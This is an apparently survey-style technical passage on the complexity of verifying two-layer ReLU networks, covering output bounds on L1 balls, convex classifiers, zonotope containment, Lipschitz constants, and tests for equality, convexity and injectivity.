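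Even the maximum-cut network becomes easy to verify on the L1 ball. If all coordinates of x* are equal, changing one by ε puts it at distance ε from all the others, so Σ |x_i − x_j| equals ε times the number of edges at that coordinate's vertex in the graph. The maximum over the ball is therefore ε times the largest number of edges at any vertex, which can be found by counting.

This is consistent with the theorem that verification is coNP-hard on every reasonable sequence of input sets, which applies to L1 balls because they contain an ordinary ball of full dimension. Froese and colleagues (2024) proved the theorem by translating positivity for networks without biases, whose output weights have both signs. If the output weights are all nonnegative, positivity is trivial because the network is positive somewhere unless it is zero everywhere.

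With mixed signs, checking the corners can give the wrong answer. Take

f(x) = |x1 − x3| + |x1 − x4| + |x2 − x3| + |x2 − x4| − 3|x1 − x2| − 3|x3 − x4|

on the L1 ball of radius 1 around the origin. At each of the eight corners, f is 2 − 3 = −1. But f(1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) = 2, so the property f ≤ 0 fails.

Verification remains tractable when only a few output weights are negative. If m neurons have negative output weights, their hyperplanes divide P into regions on which f is convex. The maximum of f over P therefore lies at a corner of one of these regions, and each such corner lies on a face of P of dimension at most m. When P is an L1 ball and m is fixed, the number of these faces is polynomial in the input dimension. With m = 1 and 784 inputs, the verifier evaluates f at the ball's 1,568 corners and at most one other point on each of its 1,227,744 edges.

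### Classifiers designed to be convex

A designer can choose the signs so that the property that needs verifying is the easy one to verify. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) does this for classifiers with two classes, only one of which, the sensitive class, needs protection. For example, a spammer wants a filter to accept spam as normal mail but has no reason to make it mark normal mail as spam. The paper's classifier assigns an input to the sensitive class, here spam, when a convex network g has a positive output. Proving that a message will still be classified as spam after small changes then means verifying a lower bound on g.

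Their method doesn't even need a linear program. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so for any change δ of the input,

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ,

where ∇g(x) is the gradient, or any subgradient at a point where g has a kink. The right-hand side stays positive as long as the size of δ is less than

r(x) = g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖_*,

where ‖·‖_* is the dual of the norm that measures δ. For the L1 norm, the dual is the largest absolute entry of the gradient. For the maximum norm, which corresponds to a box, it is the sum of all absolute entries.

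The radius r(x) is safe but can be smaller than the true distance. For example, the network g(x) = −1 + max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 2) has value 4 and slope 3 at x = 3, so r = 4/3, but the output stays positive until x falls to 1, at distance 2. For a two-layer convex network, an LP finds the exact distance in the maximum norm or the L1 norm by minimising the size of δ subject to g(x + δ) ≤ 0, with one variable y_i per neuron as before.

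The other class is harder to verify because it requires an upper bound on g. Checking such a bound is coNP-hard for boxes, but for L1 balls, evaluating g at the 2d corners gives its exact maximum. An input-convex classifier of this kind can therefore be verified exactly in the L1 norm for both classes.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested convex networks with two hidden layers, of 200 and 50 neurons, on distinguishing handwritten 3s from 8s and on malware files converted to 512 × 512-pixel images. Computing the certified radii took about 1.6 milliseconds per digit and 3 milliseconds per malware file, while the complete verifier α,β-CROWN took about 6 seconds to check a single property. In the L1 norm, the radii matched or exceeded those of the other methods, and for malware they were about a hundred times larger than those from randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies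 of the input. In the L2 and maximum norms, they were comparable to those of the other methods but not the largest.

Convexity restricts what the classifier can learn, because the inputs outside the sensitive class, where g ≤ 0, must form a convex set. Pfrommer and colleagues found that a perfect fit can still be possible in high dimensions. Some convex ReLU network separates all the training images of cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. But the convex network they trained reached only 73.4% accuracy on those images, so for this task they applied g to x − μ and |x − μ| together, where μ is the average colour of the data. The classifier is then no longer convex in x. The tangent argument still works if one divides the radius by the Lipschitz constant of this first step, which is at most 2 in the L1 norm, but a single LP no longer gives the exact distance.

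With more than two classes, the sign condition must also hold for each pair being compared. Verifying class A against class B requires a lower bound on A's output minus B's. This is the easy direction if every neuron's output weight for A is at least its weight for B. Verifying B against A is then the hard direction, unless the two outputs differ only by a constant.

### Positivity as a question about zonotopes

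Without biases, the zonotopes Z⁺ and Z⁻ from the hardness proofs describe the split into positive and negative output weights geometrically. As in those proofs, let c = 0 and let every output weight be +1 or −1.

The support function of a set Z gives, for each direction x, the maximum of y·x over the points y in Z. The network is the difference between two of these functions:

f(x) = h⁺(x) − h⁻(x),

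where h⁺ and h⁻ are the support functions of Z⁺ and Z⁻. Froese and colleagues (2026) use this to prove the equivalence between positivity and non-containment:

- If Z⁺ lies in Z⁻, a maximum over Z⁺ is at most the maximum over Z⁻. So h⁺(x) ≤ h⁻(x) for every x, and f is never positive.
- If some point y* of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻, a hyperplane separates it from Z⁻, because Z⁻ is closed and convex. So there are a direction x and a number b with y*·x > b and y·x < b for every y in Z⁻. Then h⁺(x) > b > h⁻(x), and f(x) > 0.

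The second part also produces a counterexample to f ≤ 0, namely the direction perpendicular to the separating hyperplane.

In the running example, Z⁺ is the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), and Z⁻ is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The point (1, −1) lies in Z⁺ but not in Z⁻. The direction x = (1, −1) separates them, since y·x is 2 at y = (1, −1) and 0 for every y in Z⁻, and f(1, −1) = 2. If we replace the negative part by −|x1| − |x2|, Z⁻ becomes the square [−1, 1]², which contains Z⁺. This proves that |x1 − x2| ≤ |x1| + |x2| for all inputs.

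Because Z⁻ is convex, it contains Z⁺ if it contains every corner of Z⁺. Each corner is the sum of the vectors w_i over some subset S of the k positively weighted neurons. A corner y lies in Z⁻ exactly when some numbers a_j between 0 and 1 satisfy Σ a_j w_j = y, where the sum runs over the negatively weighted neurons. A linear program can check this condition. That program is the dual of maximising f_S over all inputs, and the maximum is 0 if y lies in Z⁻ and infinite otherwise.

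There are at most 2^k corners, and O(k^(d−1)) for fixed d. The n^(d−1) · poly(N) method described earlier therefore takes k^(d−1) · poly(N) time, and the exponential part depends only on the size of the inner zonotope.

Conversely, any two zonotopes generated by segments from the origin define a two-layer network without biases, so the lower bounds also apply to zonotope containment. Froese and colleagues (2026) conclude that deciding whether one zonotope is not contained in another is W[1]-hard with respect to d.

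For convex networks, approximation is easier than these lower bounds might suggest. Let f(x) = Σ |a_i·x| with n terms. Froese and colleagues (2026) apply an algorithm by Cohen and Peng (2015) that replaces the n vectors a_i with O(d log d / ε²) new ones. With high probability, the new sum is within a factor of 1 + ε of f(x) for every x. They use this to estimate the largest norm of a point in a zonotope, but it also helps with verification, because listing the regions of the smaller network gives the maximum of f over any bounded P to within the same factor, in time g(d, ε) · poly(N). For fixed ε, this is fixed-parameter tractable in d, whereas with mixed signs, approximating the maximum within any factor is W[1]-hard.

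## Computing the exact Lipschitz constant

The methods so far check one property on one input set. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's output can change anywhere, so a single number gives a guarantee around every input. The L_p-Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖_p for all x and y,

where ‖x‖_p = (Σ |x_j|^p)^(1/p) and ‖x‖_∞ is the largest absolute entry of x.

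Suppose the property is f ≤ t and f(x*) < t. Then there is no counterexample within a distance of (t − f(x*))/L from x*, because the output cannot rise above t there. For a classifier, f is again a difference between two outputs, and t = 0. There may be no counterexample beyond this distance either, because f may be steep only far away from x*.

### The steepest linear region

On a linear region with gradient a, a step h changes the output by a·h. The largest change from a step of length 1 is the dual norm of a. The dual of the L_p norm is the L_q norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the L2 norm is its own dual.

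The Lipschitz constant is therefore at least the largest dual norm of any region's gradient. It is also no larger, because the line segment from x to y passes through finitely many regions, and on each piece the output changes by at most this largest dual norm times the length of the piece. The lengths add up to ‖x − y‖_p.

The running example

f(x) = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) − max(0, x1 + x2)

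has the gradients (0, −2), (1, −1), (−2, 0) and (−1, 1) on its four regions. Their L2 lengths are 2, √2, 2 and √2, so the L2 constant is 2.

A common shortcut is to bound the constant by the product of the layers' norms. Because the ReLU never increases distances, the constant is at most the length of the output weight vector times the largest factor by which the first layer stretches a vector. Here the output weights (1, 1, −1) have length √3 and the first layer stretches vectors by up to 2, so the bound is 2√3, or about 3.46. This is too large because the direction that the first layer stretches most is not the one in which the output weights have the greatest effect.

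The exact constant guarantees that f ≤ 1 within a distance of 1/2 from any input where f is zero, while the product guarantees this only within 0.29. The radius 1/2 is the best possible at (1, 0), since f reaches 1 at (1, −1/2). The function is also zero at the origin, but the nearest points where f = 1 are about 0.71 away.

A verifier can compute the constant by listing the linear regions and taking the largest dual norm of their gradients, which takes n^d · poly(N) time. For the L2 norm, it can compare squared lengths to avoid square roots. For other values of p, Froese and colleagues (2026) assume a subroutine that compares a vector's norm with a threshold. If only inputs in a convex set P matter, the verifier needs to check only the regions that meet the interior of P, and the constant may be smaller. In the running example, the constant is √2 on a small box around (−1, 0).

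Activation patterns without a full-dimensional region must stay out of the list. In the verification algorithm, an extra linear program for such a pattern does no harm, but here an extra gradient can. The network

max(0, x1) − max(0, −x1) − max(0, 2·x1 + x2)

has the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, −1), so its L2 constant is √2. On the half-line where x1 = 0 and x2 > 0, only the third neuron is active, and the formula for this pattern has the gradient (−2, −1), whose length is √5.

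### Hardness for mixed output weights

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the L2 constant of a two-layer network exactly is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues (2026) extended this to every p in (0, ∞] and also proved W[1]-hardness with respect to d. (For p < 1, ‖x‖_p is not a norm, but the formula still holds with the maximum norm of the gradients.)

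Their proof reuses the network f built from a coloured graph, whose T colour and pair terms can all be positive at the same input only if the graph has the clique. The new network has one more input, y, which shifts all the others:

h(x, y) = f(x_1 + T·y, …, x_k + T·y).

On the rising side of a spike, a colour term has slope 8 in its own input and therefore slope 8T in y. A pair term has slope 4 in the sum of two inputs, and this sum grows by 2T when y grows by 1, so its slope in y is also 8T. If the clique exists, all T terms rise together at an input just below the labels of its vertices, and the total slope in y is 8T².

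If there is no clique, at least one term is zero on every region. The dual norm of each gradient is then at most

8(T + 1)(T − 1) = 8T² − 8,

whatever p is. For the earlier graph with three colours, T is 6, so the constant is at least 288 with the clique and at most 280 without it.

The two cases differ only by a factor of about 1 + 1/T², so the reduction does not rule out a good approximation. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) and later papers rule one out for networks with more layers.

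### A formula for convex networks

If all output weights are positive, the biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant. Far from the origin, the biases hardly matter, so every gradient of the bias-free network is also a gradient of f. The remaining gradients of f are weighted averages of these, so none of them is longer than the longest bias-free gradient.

With mixed signs, the biases affect the Lipschitz constant. For example, a spike from the clique network has slope 8, but without biases its three neurons cancel and the slope is zero everywhere.

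For a convex network without biases, the gradients are the corners of a polytope called the Newton polytope of f. In the two-layer case, this polytope is the zonotope generated by the vectors v_i = λ_i w_i. A norm is convex, so it reaches its maximum over the polytope at a corner, and the L_p Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest L_q norm of any point in the polytope.

Both the number of corners and the number of inequalities needed to describe the polytope directly can be exponential in d. *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations* (Hertrich and Loho, 2024) gives a compact description with extra variables, which works for convex networks of any depth. It uses the same two inequalities per neuron as the linear program for lower bounds, so 2s inequalities describe the set of points (x, t) with t ≥ f(x) for a network with s neurons, including the output. Duality turns these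 into an equally small description of the Newton polytope.

Froese and colleagues (2026) use this description to compute two of the constants with linear programs:

- For the L1 constant, the dual is the maximum norm. Maximising y_j and −y_j over the polytope for each coordinate j takes 2d linear programs.
- For the L∞ constant, the dual is the L1 norm, which is the largest value of s·y over all vectors s with entries +1 and −1. This takes 2^d linear programs.

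The L1 constant is therefore computable in polynomial time, and the L∞ constant is fixed-parameter tractable in d.

No linear programs are needed, because the maximum of s·y over the Newton polytope is, by definition, the value of the bias-free network at the input s. It is enough to evaluate this network at the 2d corners of the L1 ball for the L1 constant and at the 2^d corners of the cube [−1, 1]^d for the L∞ constant. In general, the L_p constant of a convex network is the maximum of its bias-free version over the unit ball of the L_p norm. It is therefore a special case of the upper bounds in the previous section, which are easy to verify on L1 balls and hard to verify on boxes.

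For two layers, evaluating the network at the inputs with a single entry of +1 or −1 gives a closed formula. Write the vectors v_i as the rows of a matrix. In each column j, add up the positive entries and, separately, the absolute values of the negative entries:

L_1(f) = max over j of max( Σ_i max(0, v_ij), Σ_i max(0, −v_ij) ).

The formula takes a number of steps proportional to n·d. For example, the convex network

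g(x) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + max(0, 1 − x1) + max(0, 1 − x2)

has the rows (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). In each column, the positive entries add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1, so the L1 constant is 1. Without its biases, the network has the value 2 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the value 1 at the other two corners of the square, so the L∞ constant is 2.

With mixed signs, the column formula still gives an upper bound, because every gradient is the sum of some subset of the vectors v_i. The bound may not be exact, because there may be no region where the active neurons are exactly those in the worst subset. For example, the three neurons of a colour spike have slopes 8, −16 and 8, so the formula gives 16, but the true constant is 8.

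Convexity limits what a network of moderate size can compute. Ordinary algorithms can find the largest total weight of a matching (a set of edges without common endpoints) in polynomial time. Hertrich and Loho used the compact description to show that a convex network needs 2^Ω(n) neurons to compute this weight for a complete graph with n vertices, however deep the network is.

### Norms between L1 and L∞

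For the other norms, including L2, computing the Lipschitz constant of a convex two-layer network means solving the Longest Vector Sum problem, which is to find the subset of the vectors v_1, …, v_n whose sum is longest.

The maximum-cut problem reduces to computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a two-layer ReLU network. Given a graph, we direct each edge and build a network with one input per edge and one neuron per vertex. A neuron's weight is +1 for each edge that leaves its vertex, −1 for each edge that enters it and 0 for all others. Every output weight is 1. When we add the weight vectors of a set S of vertices, the entries for edges inside S cancel, and each edge between S and the rest of the graph contributes an entry of +1 or −1. The squared length of the sum is therefore the number of edges in the cut. The L2 constant of the network is the square root of the maximum cut, and the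 L∞ constant is the maximum cut itself, so both are NP-hard to compute, even though the network is convex. The L1 constant is 1 for every graph that has an edge.

This network has one input per edge, so this construction does not settle whether the problem becomes easier in low dimension. *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* (Knauer, König and Werner, 2013) studied the same question for polytopes described by inequalities. Hardness for such polytopes does not imply hardness for zonotopes, because a zonotope may need exponentially more inequalities than generators.

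Three papers answered the question independently in August 2026. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, proved W[1]-hardness in d for the L2 norm. Das and colleagues proved it for the Lp norm for every fixed rational p strictly between 1 and ∞. According to their comparison, Cao, Qi and Wang (2026) did too. Das and colleagues also mention an earlier proof for the L2 norm by a pipeline of AI agents.

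| Norm for input changes | Convex two-layer network | Mixed output weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2d evaluations | n^d · poly(N), W[1]-hard |
| L∞ | 2^d evaluations | n^d · poly(N), W[1]-hard |
| L_p with 1 < p < ∞ | n^(d−1) · poly(N), W[1]-hard for rational p | n^d · poly(N), W[1]-hard |

These proofs are difficult because a reduction from a graph problem must select exactly one vertex from each group, but a zonotope allows any subset of its generators. The proofs also cannot use cancellation between positive and negative output weights, which produced the spikes in the earlier proof.

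All the proofs solve this with points on a circle or, for other values of p, on the corresponding L_p curve. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana represent each candidate vertex of a group as a point on one half of a circle. These points and their opposites are the corners of a polygon. Half of the polygon's edges, used as generators from a fixed starting corner, produce the whole polygon. The polygon touches the circle only at its corners, so a subset of generators reaches the full radius only if it ends at a candidate or the point opposite one.

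With three candidates at angles of 0°, 60° and 120° on the unit circle, the polygon is a regular hexagon, and three of its edges serve as generators. Six of the eight subsets lead to the six corners. The other two encode no candidate and lead to the centre, so they have length zero in these coordinates.

Extra coordinates then test whether the choices are consistent. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana start from the problem of finding a copy of a small pattern graph inside a larger graph. One selector chooses a vertex of the larger graph for each vertex of the pattern, and another chooses an edge for each edge of the pattern. Each selected vertex adds its own identifying unit vector to a pair of shared coordinates, and each selected edge adds its endpoint's vector to the same pair. The sum of two unit vectors has squared length 4 if they are equal and less than 4 otherwise, so the total length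 is largest exactly when the endpoints of the selected edges all match the selected vertices.

For a pattern with k vertices, the construction needs 11k + 1 inputs. Every output weight is 1 and each neuron has at most nine nonzero integer weights, so sparse connections don't make the problem easier. For the L2 norm, Das and colleagues reduce from the coloured clique problem using only 2k inputs. An algorithm with an exponent much smaller than d would therefore find cliques much faster than any known method.

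### Approximating the constant

For convex networks, approximating the Lipschitz constant can be fixed-parameter tractable in d, unlike computing it exactly. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana describe a method for the L2 norm that uses a finite set of directions, chosen so that every direction is close to one of them. For each chosen direction u, the method adds up the vectors v_i with v_i·u > 0. It then returns the length of the longest sum.

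To see why this works, let z be the longest vector in the zonotope and R its length. Some chosen direction u is at a distance of at most ρ from z/R. The sum for u has the largest possible product with u, so its length is at least

u·z ≥ R(1 − ρ²/2).

With ρ² = 2ε/(1 + ε), this equals R/(1 + ε). In the plane, 23 evenly spaced directions are enough for ε = 0.01, however many neurons the network has. In d dimensions, the number of directions is (1/ε)^O(d).

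Another approach reduces the number of generators. Since max(0, z) = (z + |z|)/2, the bias-free network is half the sum of the linear functions v_i·x plus half the sum of their absolute values. The linear part only determines the centre of the zonotope, so it can stay unchanged. Cohen and Peng's algorithm replaces the vectors in the second part with O(d log d / ε²) new ones. Every point of the centred zonotope is within R of the origin, so this changes the largest norm by at most about εR.

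Froese and colleagues (2026) then list the corners of the smaller zonotope and take the largest norm, which works for any norm. If the constant hidden in the O were 1, about 800 generators would remain for a network with a million neurons and five inputs at ε = 0.1, and the number of corners would fall from at most 8 × 10^22 to about 3 × 10^10. Froese and colleagues note that an older randomised method by Shenmaier (2018), which runs in time (1 + 2/ε)^d · poly(d, n), has a better worst-case guarantee.

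*Linear-size ℓ1 sparsifiers* (2026) removes the logarithm, showing that O(d/ε²) generators are enough. But no polynomial-time construction of linear size is known for general zonotopes, according to *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026).

Cao, Qi and Wang gave a deterministic scheme for every fixed rational p between 1 and ∞. As Das and colleagues report, its running time is

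g(d) · ε^(−(d−1)/2) · poly(N, log(1/ε)),

where g depends on p. For five inputs and ε = 0.01, the factor that depends on ε is 10^4, while Shenmaier's factor (1 + 2/ε)^d is about 3 × 10^11. The function g also affects the comparison, so the ratio of the actual running times may be quite different. The exponent (d − 1)/2 has a geometric explanation in the L2 case: an error of ε allows directions to be about √ε apart, and the sphere of directions has dimension d − 1.

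All these methods become too slow when d is large. Eisenbrand and colleagues gave a randomised algorithm that runs in polynomial time even when d grows, but it is only guaranteed to approximate the largest norm to within a factor of O(√(d/log d)). It works for any norm, and better factors are known for some norms.

An approximate constant can give a valid robustness guarantee if the verifier scales it up to an upper bound on L. The method with finitely many directions returns a number a between L/(1 + ε) and L. Dividing the margin t − f(x*) by a could give too large a radius. Dividing it by (1 + ε)a is safe, and the resulting radius is smaller than the one L would give by at most a factor of 1 + ε. With a randomised method, the guarantee has a small probability of being false unless a separate check confirms the bound.

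Deciding exactly whether L ≤ ℓ for a threshold ℓ is harder. The answer is "yes" if (1 + ε)a ≤ ℓ and "no" if a > ℓ, but otherwise the estimate does not determine the answer. In the networks of Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, the two possible values of the constant differ by a relative amount that shrinks only polynomially with the size of the graph. A deterministic approximation scheme that ran in g(d) · poly(N, 1/ε) time could use an ε small enough to distinguish these values and would solve a W[1]-hard problem in fixed-parameter time, so no such scheme exists unless FPT = W[1].

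## Testing equality, convexity and injectivity

Output bounds and Lipschitz constants are hard to compute because they depend on how the contributions of many neurons add up on a single region. A verifier can answer some other questions by looking at one hyperplane at a time. This lets it decide in polynomial time, in any dimension, whether a two-layer network is affine, convex or identically zero, and whether two such networks are equal. Deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, is coNP-complete but fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs.

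### The change of slope across a hyperplane

Each hidden neuron bends the function along a hyperplane. If several neurons share a hyperplane, their bends add up and may cancel, so the test treats them as a group.

A neuron with w_i = 0 only contributes a constant, which we add to c. For every other neuron, divide the list (w_i, b_i) by the first nonzero entry of w_i. Two neurons have the same hyperplane exactly when the resulting lists are equal, so sorting the lists finds the groups. Each list also defines an affine function g, and the weighted sum of every neuron in the group is r_i·g for some number r_i ≠ 0. Because max(0, −g) = max(0, g) − g, the group as a whole contributes

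K · max(0, g) + (an affine function), where K = Σ λ_i |r_i|.

The total K measures how much the slope of f changes across the hyperplane. If every total is zero, f is affine. If no total is negative, f is a sum of convex functions and therefore convex.

The converse also holds. Let p be a point that lies on one group's hyperplane and on no other. Near p, all the other groups are affine, so f is an affine function plus K · max(0, g). If K is not zero, f has a kink at p, so it is not affine. If K is negative, the slope of f decreases across the hyperplane at p, so f is not convex.

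The following table shows the test applied to three networks. The first is the running example, max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) − max(0, x1 + x2), and the last is a spike from the clique network.

| Network | Hyperplane | Total K | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | x1 = x2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | |
| | x1 + x2 = 0 | −1 | not convex |
| max(0, 2t) − 2·max(0, −t) | t = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 | affine |
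| max(0, 8t + 1) − 2·max(0, 8t) + max(0, 8t − 1) | t = −1/8 | 8 | |
| | t = 0 | −16 | not convex |
| | t = 1/8 | 8 | |

The spike's totals add up to zero, but they belong to different hyperplanes and so do not cancel.

If f is affine, its values at the origin and at the d unit vectors determine it, so f is zero everywhere exactly when these d + 1 values are all zero. The second network in the table is 0 at t = 0 and 2 at t = 1, so it is the function 2t.

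The test needs only division, sorting and addition, not linear programming. Froese and colleagues (2024) gave a polynomial-time test for the zero function in networks without biases. Stargalla and colleagues extended it to networks with biases and to affine functions other than zero, and Froese and colleagues (2026) describe the version for convexity. The method depends on having one hidden layer, where a kink always runs along an entire hyperplane. With a second hidden layer, all of these questions become hard.

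If only the inputs in a full-dimensional polyhedron P matter, the verifier can ignore every hyperplane that misses the interior of P. It can identify these by solving two linear programs per hyperplane. For instance, the running example equals |x1 − x2| on the half-plane x1 + x2 ≤ 0, so it is convex there.

Stargalla and colleagues used their test to decide whether a network has more than one linear region. But they proved that finding the exact number of regions is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. This holds even if every output weight is 1 and all biases are zero.

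### Finding a point that proves the answer

When the test fails, a user may want to see an input that proves it. Let p be a point on only one group's hyperplane, as before, let w be the weight vector of g, and let δ be small enough that no other hyperplane separates p − δw from p + δw. Then

f(p + δw) + f(p − δw) − 2·f(p) = K · δ · |w|²,

where |w| is the length of w. If K is not zero, at least one of the three values of f is not zero either, so one of the three points proves that f is not the zero function. If K is negative, the value in the middle is larger than the average of the other two, which proves that f is not convex.

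In the running example, take p = (1, −1) on the line x1 + x2 = 0, with w = (1, 1) and δ = 1/2. The network's values at (0.5, −1.5), (1, −1) and (1.5, −0.5) are 2, 2 and 1. The middle value is above 1.5, the average of the outer two, and the formula gives 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, as expected.

We still need to find p in polynomial time. We describe the points of the hyperplane by d − 1 free coordinates and try the points (s, s², …, s^(d−1)) for s = 1, 2, 3 and so on. On this curve, the affine function of any other group becomes a nonzero polynomial in s of degree at most d − 1, so it vanishes for at most d − 1 values of s. With n groups, one of the first (n − 1)(d − 1) + 1 points therefore lies on none of the other hyperplanes. For 100 neurons and 10 inputs, we need at most 892 attempts.

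Froese and colleagues (2024) used an input where a network is nonzero to compare surjectivity with positivity. A network with one output is surjective, meaning it reaches every real number, exactly when its version without biases takes both positive and negative values, because the biases change the output by at most a constant. If the bias-free network is not zero everywhere, the zero test finds an input where it is positive or negative. Deciding whether the opposite sign also occurs is the positivity problem, which is NP-hard.

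### Convex functions with negative output weights

The function 2t is convex even though one of the two neurons in the table has a negative output weight. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025) proved in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* that this can happen only when neurons share a hyperplane. If all the hyperplanes are different and no weight vector is zero, a two-layer network is convex exactly when every output weight is nonnegative.

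To check that any continuous piecewise linear function is convex, it is enough to compare the gradients on the two sides of each facet between neighbouring regions. In a two-layer network, the change in gradient is the same across every facet of a given hyperplane, so one check per hyperplane is enough. A hundred planes in three dimensions can have 495,100 facets, but they need only 100 checks.

Gagneux and colleagues conclude that every convex function computed by a two-layer network can also be computed with nonnegative output weights and no additional neurons, provided that the output layer may add an affine function of the input. The affine term is necessary because, without it, the output of a network with nonnegative output weights never falls below its constant c, while the convex function 2t has no lower bound.

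The earlier method for verifying lower bounds with a single linear program therefore works for every convex two-layer network, once the verifier merges the neurons on each hyperplane and adds the affine term to the objective.

### When two networks are equal

If f and g are two-layer networks, then f − g is too. Its hidden layer contains the neurons of both, with the output weights of g negated. The two networks compute the same function exactly when f − g is identically zero, so the zero test decides equality in polynomial time. For networks with several outputs, the verifier tests each output separately.

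Consider these two networks:

- f(x) = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2) + max(0, −x1),
- g(x) = max(0, x2 − x1) + max(0, −x2) + max(0, x1).

The networks f and g have no neuron in common. In f − g, the six neurons form three groups, on the lines x1 = x2, x2 = 0 and x1 = 0. Each group contains one neuron from f and one from g, whose total is 1 − 1 = 0, so f − g is affine. It is zero at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so f = g everywhere.

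f = g holds exactly when both f − g ≤ 0 and f − g ≥ 0 hold. Checking both inequalities together takes polynomial time, although checking either one alone is coNP-hard. Equality is easier to check because a single kink that does not cancel refutes it, whereas refuting an inequality requires finding an input where f − g has the wrong sign.

Testing for exact equality is useful for checking that a simplification, such as merging or deleting neurons, has not changed the function a network computes. The test is too strict for a network that has been retrained or stored with fewer digits, because a tiny change to one weight usually moves a hyperplane, and the kinks no longer cancel. For these networks, one would want to know whether the outputs differ by at most some tolerance ε.

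### Approximate equality is hard

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving approximate equality of ReLU networks is coNP-complete for any L_p norm used to measure the difference between outputs. The proof reduces from verification of a single network. It combines that network with an encoding of the constraints to build a second network, so that the two differ by at least ε somewhere exactly when the original problem has a solution. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) points out that the argument for membership in NP has the same gap as Katz and colleagues' argument. Sälzer and Lange's repair also works here for two-layer networks with one output, because the difference of two such networks is again a two-layer network.

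The maximum-cut network gives a short proof of hardness for two layers. Let h(x) = Σ |x_i − x_j| on the cube [0, 1]^V, and compare it with the constant t/2. Since h is never negative,

|h(x) − t/2| ≤ t/2 for every x in the cube

holds exactly when h ≤ t on the cube, which means that no cut has more than t edges. Approximate equality is therefore coNP-hard even if one network is constant and the other is convex. For the triangle, whose maximum cut is 2, h stays within 1 of the constant 1 but not within 0.9 of it.

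Deciding whether two networks differ by more than ε somewhere is still W[1]-hard with respect to d when all inputs are allowed instead of only those in a box. The clique network f takes only nonnegative values, and its maximum over ℝ^k is T if the graph has the clique and at most T − 1 if it does not. So f stays within (T − 1)/2 of the constant (T − 1)/2 exactly when there is no clique. When d is small, listing the regions of f − g gives the largest difference between two networks f and g exactly, in n^d · poly(N) time, where n is the total number of neurons in both networks.

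For classifiers, one might require only that both networks always choose the same class, regardless of the size of their outputs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* proves that finding a violation of this requirement is NP-complete. The earlier proof for approximate equality does not apply directly, because a different choice of class requires one output to be strictly larger than another.

The maximum-cut network h again shows why it is hard to test whether two two-layer classifiers agree. Let the first classifier have outputs h(x) and t + 1/2, where t is a whole number, and let the second have constant outputs 0 and 1, so it always chooses the second class. The largest value of h on the cube is the maximum cut, which is a whole number, so the two classifiers agree on the whole cube exactly when the maximum cut is at most t.

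### Injective layers and the rank of the active neurons

A map is injective if it sends different inputs to different outputs. Generative models and methods for inverse problems need injectivity when they must recover an input from its output. Injectivity can also be undesirable, because an output may then reveal private data about the input.

The results concern a ReLU layer x ↦ max(0, Wx + b) with n outputs, one per neuron. Adding an output layer can destroy injectivity. The layer with outputs max(0, t) and max(0, −t) is injective, but the sum of its outputs, |t|, is not. Froese and colleagues (2026) describe the algorithm below as one for two-layer networks, but the 2024 proof covers only the hidden layer.

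Froese and colleagues (2024) proved that a layer is injective exactly when the weight vectors of the active neurons have rank d on every linear region. The rank condition is necessary because a lower rank on some region would leave a direction v orthogonal to all the active weight vectors there. A small step along v inside the region would then change the input but none of the outputs.

For the other direction, suppose x and y are different inputs with the same output, and let m be their midpoint. A neuron that is active at m is active at x or y. Because the outputs agree, it is then active at both, with the same weighted sum, so its weight vector is orthogonal to x − y. If a neuron's weighted sum is zero at m, it is zero at both x and y, and the weight vector is again orthogonal to x − y. All other neurons are inactive near m. So on any region that touches m, the active weight vectors are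 all orthogonal to x − y, and their rank is below d.

The hidden layer of the running example is not injective, because only neuron 1 is active on the region where x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 < 0. The inputs (0, −1) and (−1, −2) both give the output (1, 0, 0). Adding a fourth neuron, max(0, −x1 − x2), makes the layer injective, since each of the four regions then has two active neurons with independent weight vectors.

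An injective layer with d inputs needs at least 2d neurons, so four is the minimum for two inputs. If we move far enough from the origin in opposite directions, along a line that is not parallel to any neuron's hyperplane, no neuron is active at both ends. Injectivity requires at least d active neurons at each end, which gives the bound of 2d.

Biases affect whether a layer is injective. Puthawala and colleagues (2022), who found the rank criterion for layers without biases, also stated that one can remove biases by zeroing the weight vector of every neuron that has a negative bias. Froese and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample with one input. The layer with outputs max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − x) is injective, but removing its biases this way leaves 0 and max(0, −x), which are both 0 for every positive x.

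### Injectivity is coNP-complete

A region whose active neurons have rank below d is a short proof that a layer is not injective, so deciding injectivity is in coNP. To prove hardness, Froese and colleagues (2024) use a problem about directed graphs, which they first prove is NP-hard. The problem is to decide whether a graph can be disconnected by removing a set of arcs that contains no directed cycle, where connectivity ignores the directions of the remaining arcs.

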